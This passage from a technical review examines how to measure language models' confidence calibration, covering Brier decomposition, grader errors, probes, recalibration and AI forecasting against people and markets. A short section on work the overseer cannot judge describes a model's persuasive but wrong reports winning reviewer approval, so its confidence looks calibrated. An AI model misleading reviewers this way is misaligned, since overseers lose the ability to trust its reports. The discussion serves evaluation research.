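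Both methods select or weight answers by their outcomes, which meteorologists try to avoid. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), for example, defines extreme heat by thresholds from past temperatures and scores the forecasts for every day, not just the days when records fell. The questions that both models got wrong are still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out which model was more confident in its errors.

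Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and treat the shared pool as a diagnostic tool. But for Brier scores, the shared pool is the closest equivalent to two services forecasting the same rain. Both models state a probability that the same answer is correct, so the uncertainty is equal and the raw scores are comparable. The shared pool measures how well a model judges a given set of answers, which may differ from how well it judges its own. Models may also favour answers they wrote themselves.

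Comparisons also depend on how the tester handles missing confidences. Ghosh and colleagues had verbalized confidence for 1,166 test answers but sampling agreement for 2,451, partly because they excluded verbalized confidence when a model used fewer than three different values on a question set. On all available answers, the ECE was 0.036 for verbalized confidence and 0.043 for sampling agreement, too close to tell which was better calibrated. On the 842 answers that had all three of their signals, the values were 0.037 and 0.070, so the near tie had come from comparing the two on different questions.

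Replacing a missing confidence with zero is a poor solution because it treats a technical failure as certainty that the answer is wrong. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* did this for one method when a technical step failed. If 5% of the confidences are missing and 80% of those answers are correct, using zeros adds 0.04 to the Brier score, whereas using 80% would add only 0.008. A fair test compares methods on the items they share, then on all items, with a base rate from separate data replacing any missing confidences. It should also count refusals separately, because a model that declines hard questions raises the accuracy of the answers it does give.

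### When the grader is wrong

Let q₁ be the probability that a grader accepts a correct answer and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected share of answers that the grader accepts is

q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an equivalent formula for language models that grade other models' answers. For a grader that is wrong 3% of the time in both directions, it gives these values:

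| True accuracy | Accuracy according to the grader |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 12.4% |

In the top group, the apparent error rate is almost four times the true one. A perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident at high stated probabilities and underconfident at low ones. The grader's errors also shrink the differences between groups to 94% of their true size. Resolution is calculated from the squares of these differences, so it falls by about 12%.

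If the tester knows the error rates, the formula can be reversed:

θ = (accepted share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the top group, this gives (0.9606 − 0.03) / 0.94 = 0.99. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If it were 2% instead of 3%, the estimated true accuracy would be 98.0%, and if it were 4%, the estimate would be slightly more than 100%. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from answers that people have also graded, and they widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in those rates. In one of their examples, with a much less accurate grader, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 such answers. Distinguishing 98% from 99% takes far more.

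Graders' error rates vary with the task. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that an automated grader agreed with a person on 99% of 300 short answers about images. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, the program that graded symbolic mathematics was wrong about 10% of the time, while the graders of factual answers made no errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore allows error rates to differ between parts of the test set. A single correction for the whole set would have adjusted Ghosh's factual results for errors the graders did not make.

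Human graders also make mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters with an answer key graded 120 answers and agreed on 92.5% of them. If they erred independently and equally often, each was wrong about 4% of the time, more often than the grader in the table. Human grades with that many errors can't establish whether a model is right 99% of the time when it states 99% confidence.

### Errors that favour one signal

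Grading errors do less harm if they are unrelated to the stated confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) showed that such errors move AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any confidence signal. But if the errors and the confidence have a common cause, the comparison between signals is biased.

Their main example is answer length. The probability of an answer string falls as the answer gets longer, and some automated graders, which count the words an answer shares with a reference, also mark down long answers. String probability then appears to predict correctness partly because both the probability and the grade depend on length. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence signals under seven graders. Answer length alone was competitive as a confidence signal under several of the graders based on word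 overlap or text similarity, but it came last when language models did the grading. The language models also agreed best with people's grades on a sample of 450 answers.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models to grade answers, but warn against using the same model to produce both the confidence and the grades. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may state it with high confidence and then grade it as correct, which would make the confidence look justified.

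Meteorologists have a related problem, since gauges, satellites and the computer analyses that combine their data are imperfect. According to Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, forecast evaluation has seldom dealt with it. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that in this situation proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. Ferro's corrected Brier score adjusts the penalty for each forecast. If r₀ is the chance of recording an event that did not happen and r₁ the chance of missing one that did, the penalty for a stated probability p becomes

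- event recorded: (p − 1)² − r₁(2p − 1)/(1 − r₀ − r₁)
- no event recorded: p² + r₀(2p − 1)/(1 − r₀ − r₁)

If a model states 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, a grader that mislabels 3% of answers will give it an average Brier score of 0.039. Correcting the penalties for the grader's errors brings the average down to 0.0099, the true value.

The correction assumes that, for a given true outcome, the chance of recording it wrongly does not depend on the forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* found this unrealistic for extreme heat and estimated separate error rates for ten ranges of forecast probability. The resulting score is unbiased if those rates are right, but it is no longer proper. At some temperature thresholds, whether the AI models or a conventional physics-based model scored better had depended on which of two datasets served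 as the observations, but after correction the AI models scored better with both. The equivalent for language models is to estimate error rates by having people check a sample of answers at every level of stated confidence.

### Work that the overseer cannot judge

All of these corrections need some outcomes the tester can trust. Lee and colleagues assume that people can tell whether a response is correct. Santilli and colleagues limited their study to questions with a single answer, because even people find it hard to judge correctness in tasks such as translation and summarization.

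Open-ended work also has no obvious event to forecast. A long report can be mostly right and contain one serious mistake. The tester has to decide whether "90% sure" means that the report has no errors, that it has no serious errors, or that a reviewer would approve it, and each choice gives a different base rate. Partial credit doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A stated 0.7 has a Brier score of zero if the report is certain to earn 70% of the marks, but an expected score of 0.21 if the report has a 70% chance of earning full marks and a 30% chance of earning none.

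If the event is a reviewer's approval, Ferro's result applies directly, so the score rewards good forecasts of approval. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain gauge's reading, but a model's argument may persuade the reviewer even when it is wrong. Suppose a model states 90% for each of 100 reports, of which 70 are sound. The reviewer approves all 70, along with 20 of the 30 flawed ones. The approval rate is 90%, so the model appears perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident by 20 percentage points about whether the reports are sound.

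To correct this, the tester has to know that the reviewer catches only a third of the flawed reports, which nobody can measure without a way to recognize the flaws. The tester can use similar tasks with known answers, but then has to assume that the model's confidence and the reviewer's mistakes are the same on both kinds of task. The tester can avoid that assumption by waiting for later events to expose the errors, but this reveals only errors with visible consequences.

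## What the measurements show for models' answers

Most measurements of stated confidence come from short factual questions, school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, because these are the easiest to grade dependably. Two studies from autumn 2026 split the Brier score into Murphy's terms for open models. In both, stated confidence had less resolution than the signals it was compared with. Its reliability was nearly perfect in one study and very poor in the other, mainly because only the first study recalibrated it.

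### Three signals on the same 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual recall questions and three sets of mathematics questions. For each model and question set, they used 500 questions, with 60% for training the probes, 20% for calibration and 20% for the final test. They set their hypotheses and pass rules in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

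The group first checked whether verbalized confidence depends on the format of the request. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and decided whether to answer or pass. The group had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. The highest was 0.25, between labels and passing, while the correlation between numbers and passing was −0.07. The numbers varied little, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. In 27% of those cases, the model still passed when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. Under that rule, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that acted on 90% confidence would never have passed.

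For the main comparison, the group converted the labels into fixed probabilities and recalibrated them separately for each combination. All three signals were available for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of them correctly. The skill scores below are calculated from the published Brier scores and this base rate.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
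|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 0.15 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 0.25 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.28 |

Someone choosing by ECE would pick verbalized confidence, which has the worst Brier score. With 842 answers in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated signal would have a reliability term of about 0.002 by chance, so the table shows no clear miscalibration in verbalized confidence or the probe. Chance adds about the same amount to resolution, far too little to explain the difference between 0.032 and 0.064.

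Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations that contributed questions, recalibrated confidence never exceeded 50%, so an overseer who accepted only answers with confidence above 50% would have accepted none.

The comparison probably overstates how well verbalized confidence performs, because the group left out the cases with fewer than three labels and because part of the pooled resolution reflects differences in difficulty between question sets. The probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained to predict disagreement among sampled answers instead of correctness. Sampling agreement had the best Brier score but required ten answers per question, which takes about ten times the computation. All five models are small and belong to one family, so the exact values may not hold for larger ones.

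### Written confidence against a probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, without recalibrating their verbalized confidence. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, ten times per question, writing its reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They also trained a probe to predict from the activations just before the answer whether the answer would be correct. Its training data were 10,000 other questions from TriviaQA, one of the four sets, and included none from the other three.

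Their appendix gives Murphy's terms for both signals. These are the values for Qwen3-14B:

| Question set (accuracy) | Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Verbalized | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| | Probe | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Verbalized | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| | Probe | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
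| NQ-open (44%) | Verbalized | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 | 0.416 |
| | Probe | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA (7%) | Verbalized | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.532 |
| | Probe | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

(The uncertainty differs slightly within a set because some replies lacked a usable number. The three terms don't add up exactly because the bins mix different values.)

On TriviaQA, the probe's advantage of 0.103 in Brier score came about equally from better reliability and higher resolution. On EntityQuestions, its advantage was much larger and came mostly from reliability. Verbalized confidence stayed high although the model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 27%, and this overconfidence accounts for about 0.3 of the Brier score. Even with perfect recalibration, verbalized confidence would score about 0.167 on that set, compared with 0.097 for the probe.

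Because so few answers were correct on SimpleQA, the probe had its lowest Brier score there, 0.076, but also its worst result relative to the base rate. Stating the base rate for every answer would have scored 0.061. The pattern was the same for Ministral-3-8B, where the probe scored 0.116 and the base rate 0.059.

The probe was fitted to thousands of graded answers and the written numbers were not, so Xi and colleagues also recalibrated the written numbers with isotonic regression on TriviaQA. This lowered the written numbers' ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. But their Brier score was still 0.128, compared with 0.081 for the probe, so the activations contained information about correctness that the written numbers did not.

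This information mostly concerned the question rather than the particular answer. When a model had given both right and wrong answers to a question, the probe separated them only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. The group also sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question from Qwen. The answer with the highest probe score was correct for 77.8% of the questions, and the most common answer was correct for 77.1%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 87.9% of the questions. The probe could therefore help an overseer decide which questions need review, but would be little help in choosing between two conflicting answers.

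The probe also failed to detect consistent misconceptions. In a multiple-choice test, the group asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

### Asking about effort instead

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rate seven aspects of each completed task from 1 to 10. The aspects included confidence, effort, ability and pleasantness, and the 38 tasks ranged from coding to understanding people.

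Averaged across models, effort ratings had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution when high effort was treated as a sign of likely failure. Confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but were much too high. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 9 percentage points higher than confidence did. This gain is somewhat inflated because the group picked the best of several ratings after seeing the results.

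The higher resolution matters more than the lower calibration error. Effort ratings, such as 3 out of 10, are not probabilities, so the group had to convert them, and the calibration error depends on that conversion. Pleasantness also had a low calibration error, which the group attributed to ratings close to the mean.

Effort predicted failure best on tasks that required reasoning. Confidence and ability did better on factual recall, where a model can easily produce a wrong name. In a separate test on the harder tasks, the models could decline to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after reflecting on its confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash gained less than one percentage point either way because it rarely declined when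 it should have.

### Recalibrating without training

Isotonic regression can reduce overconfidence without changing the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applied it to GPT-4o and three open models that rated their confidence using ten phrases. The paper fitted the correction on 1,000 questions and applied it to another 1,000. Verbalized confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than token-level confidence, but it still helped predict when the models would decline to answer. Recalibration did not change this.

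The reduction in ECE can be large. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three models on seven question sets, and isotonic regression lowered the ECE of verbalized confidence in 19 of the 21 combinations. For Qwen3-8B, ECE across the seven sets ranged from 0.018 to 0.549 before recalibration and from 0.015 to 0.175 afterwards. The two exceptions involved other models. In both, the original ECE was already below 0.015, and recalibration raised it slightly.

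In the tests by Xi and colleagues, isotonic regression was much less effective on question sets it hadn't been fitted on. When they applied the curve fitted on TriviaQA to the other three sets, Qwen's average ECE fell only from 0.542 to 0.274.

### Which term training improves

Training can change the order of the confidences as well as their level, so it could improve both reliability and resolution. Xi and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. One, ConfTuner, is an existing method that fine-tunes the model with a version of the Brier score. It weights the penalty for each confidence the model could write by the probability of writing it.

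The second method, the group's own, teaches the model to write the probe's estimate. The original model answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores the answers. A program then replaces every confidence stated in a reply, including any in the reasoning, with the probe's score. A second model discards replies whose wording doesn't fit the new number, so that "definitely" doesn't appear next to 35%. The group then takes the model as it was before instruction training and fine-tunes it on 10,000 of the edited replies. In a variant, all replies to a question get that question's average probe score.

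| Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
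| Trained on question averages | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

The published comparison doesn't split these Brier scores into their components, but the accuracies determine the uncertainty term, and uncertainty minus the Brier score equals resolution minus reliability. On TriviaQA, this difference was 0.014 for the original model, 0.070 after isotonic regression, 0.094 for ConfTuner and 0.096 for training on probe scores. Isotonic regression removed nearly all the miscalibration, so its resolution was close to 0.070. Reliability can't be negative, so the resolution of the two trained models must be at least 0.094 and 0.096. Training therefore raised resolution by about a third and also removed most of the overconfidence.

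Fine-tuning alone does not explain the gain, because ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522 when the group left the original confidence in the training replies. In another version of the training, the target was the fraction of the model's 20 answers that were correct. This fraction estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more precisely than the probe did, but the resulting ECE on the other sets was 0.227, twice that of the version trained on probe scores. The group suggests that a model can learn the probe's ranking because its own activations contain the necessary information, whereas it can learn part of the variation in measured accuracy only by memorizing individual questions.

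Neither trained version was better on every measure. On the other sets, ConfTuner had a higher AUROC and a slightly lower Brier score, while training on probe scores gave a lower ECE. ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number. About 22% of replies also stated a confidence within their reasoning, and in 28% of those, ConfTuner's two numbers differed by more than 20 percentage points. Training on probe scores reduced this to 0.1%. The ConfTuner results come from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

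The second method also worked on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.854. On the harder, unfamiliar MMLU-Pro, ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.058 and AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.843.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, changed a model's activations while it ran instead of training it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction in the activations that predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted verbalized confidence, so the activations could move along one with little change along the other. For each question, they shifted the activations along the confidence direction far enough that the stated confidence should match a probe's estimate of accuracy. On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters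 from 0.149–0.360 to 0.033–0.107.

Their Brier scores, as low as 0.021, cannot be compared with the others in this section because they measure a model's average confidence over 50 replies against the fraction of 50 answers that were correct. This leaves out the unpredictability of single answers.

*Reinforcement learning* is a third approach, in which the model generates replies during training and learns from a numerical reward. One method, RLCR, combines a reward for correct answers with a Brier penalty. If a model states confidence p and has a probability q of being correct, its expected reward is

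q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)².

The model does best by stating p = q, and it also gains from making q larger. The penalty covers the whole Brier score, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether a model will mainly improve its reliability or its resolution.

*CALIBER* tested another reinforcement learning method, which trains confidence both before and after reasoning. Compared with other trained models, its models mainly improved calibration. Across four question sets, its 7-billion-parameter model had the best ECE on all four but was best or tied on AUROC on only two. Its 30-billion-parameter model had the best ECE on three sets, and its AUROC was within 0.014 of the best competitor's on every set.

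### Frontier models in 2026

Murphy's terms are hard to find for individual frontier models, the most capable systems available. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested some commercial models, but in their main results they averaged the terms over all 12 models. Other tests report the Brier score, ECE or AUROC.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, looking up words in well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among the four options and always states 25%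 confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the two best models. The published accuracies show that these similar scores have different causes:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution minus reliability | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
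| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 | 0.50 |

Gemini answered more questions correctly than the volunteer, but the volunteer's confidence gave more information about which answers were right. Both skill scores are too high as measures of how well each judged individual answers, because the test mixes easy questions with unanswerable ones.

Differences in accuracy also complicate the paper's conclusion that larger models are better calibrated. Within each generation, the larger model had a lower Brier score, but higher accuracy alone can lower the score. The signed gaps between confidence and accuracy are more direct evidence of calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so recalibration should improve its score. On the unknowable questions, the best models usually stated 25% but were right more often than that.

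*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on medical examination questions. Both often stated probabilities exactly on the edge between two bins, so their ECE depends on which bin those values are assigned to. Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well but was far too high, which recalibration can correct. Another model, Laya, gave its chosen answers an average probability of 72%, but fewer than 10% of them were correct.

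Exam questions have known answers that may appear in a model's training data. To avoid this, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) used mathematical conjectures. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, with a probability for each. The main analysis covers the 87 that were clearly stated and still open at the time. The proofs have been formalized in the proof checker Lean, so the grading is much more dependable than a reader's opinion. Because the model chose the conjectures and left out any with a probability below 50%, the test can't show whether it recognizes problems it is unlikely to solve.

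## What the measurements show for forecasts of real events

Language models asked whether a central bank will cut interest rates in October all forecast the same event, as weather services do. Their raw Brier scores are therefore comparable, unlike those of models that each rate their own answers. The central bank's decision settles the outcome, so nobody has to grade a reply. People and prediction markets also forecast these events, and their forecasts are a more demanding reference than the base rate.

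### Forecasts from the question alone

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* used 3,000 resolved yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, in nine categories. Four Claude models and two Qwen2.5 models saw only the question, without search results or market prices, and stated a probability. About half of the questions resolved on or after June 30, 2025, a date the paper chose to exclude outcomes the models might have learned in training. On these later questions, the Brier scores were as follows (the skill scores follow from the other two columns):

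| Model | Brier score | Base rate's score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 | −0.08 |

An appendix gives Murphy's terms for a model identified only as "Opus": reliability 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower its Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The main weakness was low resolution, which is unsurprising for a model with no current information about the events.

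Newer Claude versions scored no better than older ones. Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.017). About half of that difference came from questions about geopolitics and politics, which make up less than 7% of the total, so a few confident mistakes may explain much of it. All six models predate the current frontier models.

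Scores differed more between categories than between Claude models. Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. The paper concludes that the category matters more than the model's capacity, but it doesn't give the base rate for each category, and differences in base rates could account for part of the gap between categories.

### Outcomes a model may remember

A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. If a question resolved before that date, the outcome may be in the training data, and the test then partly measures memory. The boundary in the Polymarket study did not fully prevent this, because Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff of January 2026 and about 480 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions had resolved by then. Sonnet 4.6 still did no better than the other Claude models, so any leaked outcomes seem to have helped it little.

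Comparing raw Brier scores before and after a cutoff is a poor test for leakage. Opus scored worse on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 (0.207) than on later ones (0.193), although it could have remembered only the earlier outcomes. In Murphy's decomposition, resolution was higher on the earlier questions (0.048), as one would expect if the model remembered some outcomes, but higher uncertainty and worse reliability outweighed this in the Brier score. The intervals for the two resolutions overlap slightly, so the difference is only weak evidence of memory.

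In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) told four models to use their memory on 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024. The Brier scores ranged from 0.085 for GPT-5.5 to 0.139 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions and most of the models differ from those in the other study, but a tester who mistook such scores for a measure of forecasting skill could badly overestimate how well the models forecast.

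False memories, by contrast, were associated with worse forecasts. Bhaskara and colleagues looked at each model's memory of the ten past questions most similar to the one it was forecasting. The squared error of the forecast was about 0.02 higher for each outcome the model remembered wrongly, instead of correctly but with some wrong details. That was three times the increase for an outcome it didn't remember at all. The study can't show that false memories caused the worse forecasts, since poor training data on a subject could produce both.

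### Current systems against people

Tournaments on future events avoid the problem, because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which automated forecasters ("bots") compete with each other and with a team of ten professional forecasters. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

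100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it),

or 100 times the difference between their logarithmic scores. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots averaged −20, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, and in summer 2026 only −0.26, as Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

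The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, even with 99 questions. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer. Even with a score near zero, one team could have been better calibrated and the other better at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

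The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and bots forecast about fifty questions a season. AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Luck plays a large part in the ranking because there are so few questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches, although he works with a company that builds AI forecasters and considers them close to the best human forecasters.

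ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions.

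### What search contributes

These systems differ from the models in the Polymarket study in several ways at once. They use newer models, search for current information and usually combine several forecasts. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, isolated the effect of search by giving eight recent models the same 287 questions with and without it. The questions were about events after July 1, 2026, and the models could read only material from before that date. Converted from the paper's own index, the Brier scores for five of the models were:

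| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Without search, even the best model's score was not far below the 0.25 it would have received by always stating 50%. A newer model alone is therefore unlikely to explain the tournament results. Models that read more pages per question tended to gain more from search. Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one page per question and gained less than most.

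Search can also leak outcomes, because an old web page may contain later updates. Wang and colleagues had a language model screen the live web pages for later information, and it withheld 16% of them. They also tested the models with only an archive of pages captured before July 1. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement, so leaked outcomes can't account for most of it.

Metaculus found a less clear effect in spring 2026. A bot using the older model DeepSeek-R1 scored higher with a news search than without research, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Search also fails when the public record is misleading. Wang and colleagues traced one case in which all the published forecasts overestimated a film's opening and the models repeated the error. On 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25 both with and without search.

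### What combining forecasts contributes

For any single question,

average squared error of the forecasts = squared error of their average + variance of the forecasts.

Suppose two bots state 60% and 80% and the event happens. Their penalties are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while their combined forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09. The combined forecast improves on the average penalty because the bots disagree. Combining forecasters that make the same mistakes helps little, and the four Claude models in the Polymarket study had highly correlated errors on the later questions (0.75 on average).

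FutureEval takes the median of the bots' forecasts for yes/no questions, but the effect is similar. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 alone against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowers a team's score. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the team of the ten best.

### Which questions, and what the forecaster sees

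The choice of questions can change a Brier score more than search or aggregation can. On ForecastBench, half of the questions from prediction platforms have a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which means the events are nearly settled. Market prices have a Brier score of about 0.08 on this set, so comparing that score with the Polymarket study's 0.19 would not measure skill.

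ForecastBench also shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined how much this helps. These figures are converted from the benchmark's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of the questions:

| Forecast | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 0.102 |
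| The price itself, copied unchanged | 0.085 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the market price on the due date, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The best AI system and the superforecasters came closest to matching the market's accuracy, and the superforecasters had seen the price too. An entry's high resolution can therefore come mostly from the traders who set the price.

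Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites, so their results are better evidence that models can match the market without copying its prices. On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, the three best models with search scored slightly better than the market price. A lead that small on so few questions amounts to rough parity.

### Reliability and resolution in event forecasts

The ForecastBench announcement and the spring FutureEval report do not split their overall scores into Murphy's terms, but some smaller studies do. *CHAIN* (2026) tested a method that links events by cause and time before forecasting. Direct forecasts from a language model had a reliability term of 0.045 and a resolution term of 0.028, so they scored worse than always forecasting the base rate. The new method improved reliability to 0.014 and resolution to 0.047. In *Automating Forecasting Question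 Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), the models with better Brier scores also tended to have better reliability and resolution.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) uses the split to compare a forecaster with the market. The uncertainty term is the same for both, so any advantage must come from higher resolution, better reliability or both. The split also helps to interpret *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which found that leading models had Brier scores similar to the market's but a lower ECE, meaning that their probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. If their reliability terms were also lower, the market must have had higher resolution, meaning that it better separated events that happened from those that didn't.

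Among current models, GPT-6 Astra had an ECE of 0.058 with search and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.110, although their Brier scores differed by only 0.008. With 287 forecasts in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, so the test shows no clear miscalibration in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's ECE implies a reliability term of at least 0.012. This is larger than the difference in Brier scores, so recalibration might bring Claude Opus 5.5 level with GPT-6 Astra.

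### From events to the model's own answers

Good event forecasts don't guarantee that a model can tell which of its own answers are right. Suppose a model gives half of all events a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and is perfectly calibrated. An overseer could turn each forecast into an answer, "yes" or "no", with 90% confidence. The Brier score stays the same, but its components change:

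| | Forecast of the event | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.16 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The model separates likely events from unlikely ones very well, but its confidence gives no information about which tenth of its answers are wrong.

A tournament forecast usually comes from a system that searches for information, combines several forecasts and sometimes adjusts the result. This differs from asking a single model how sure it is about a piece of code.

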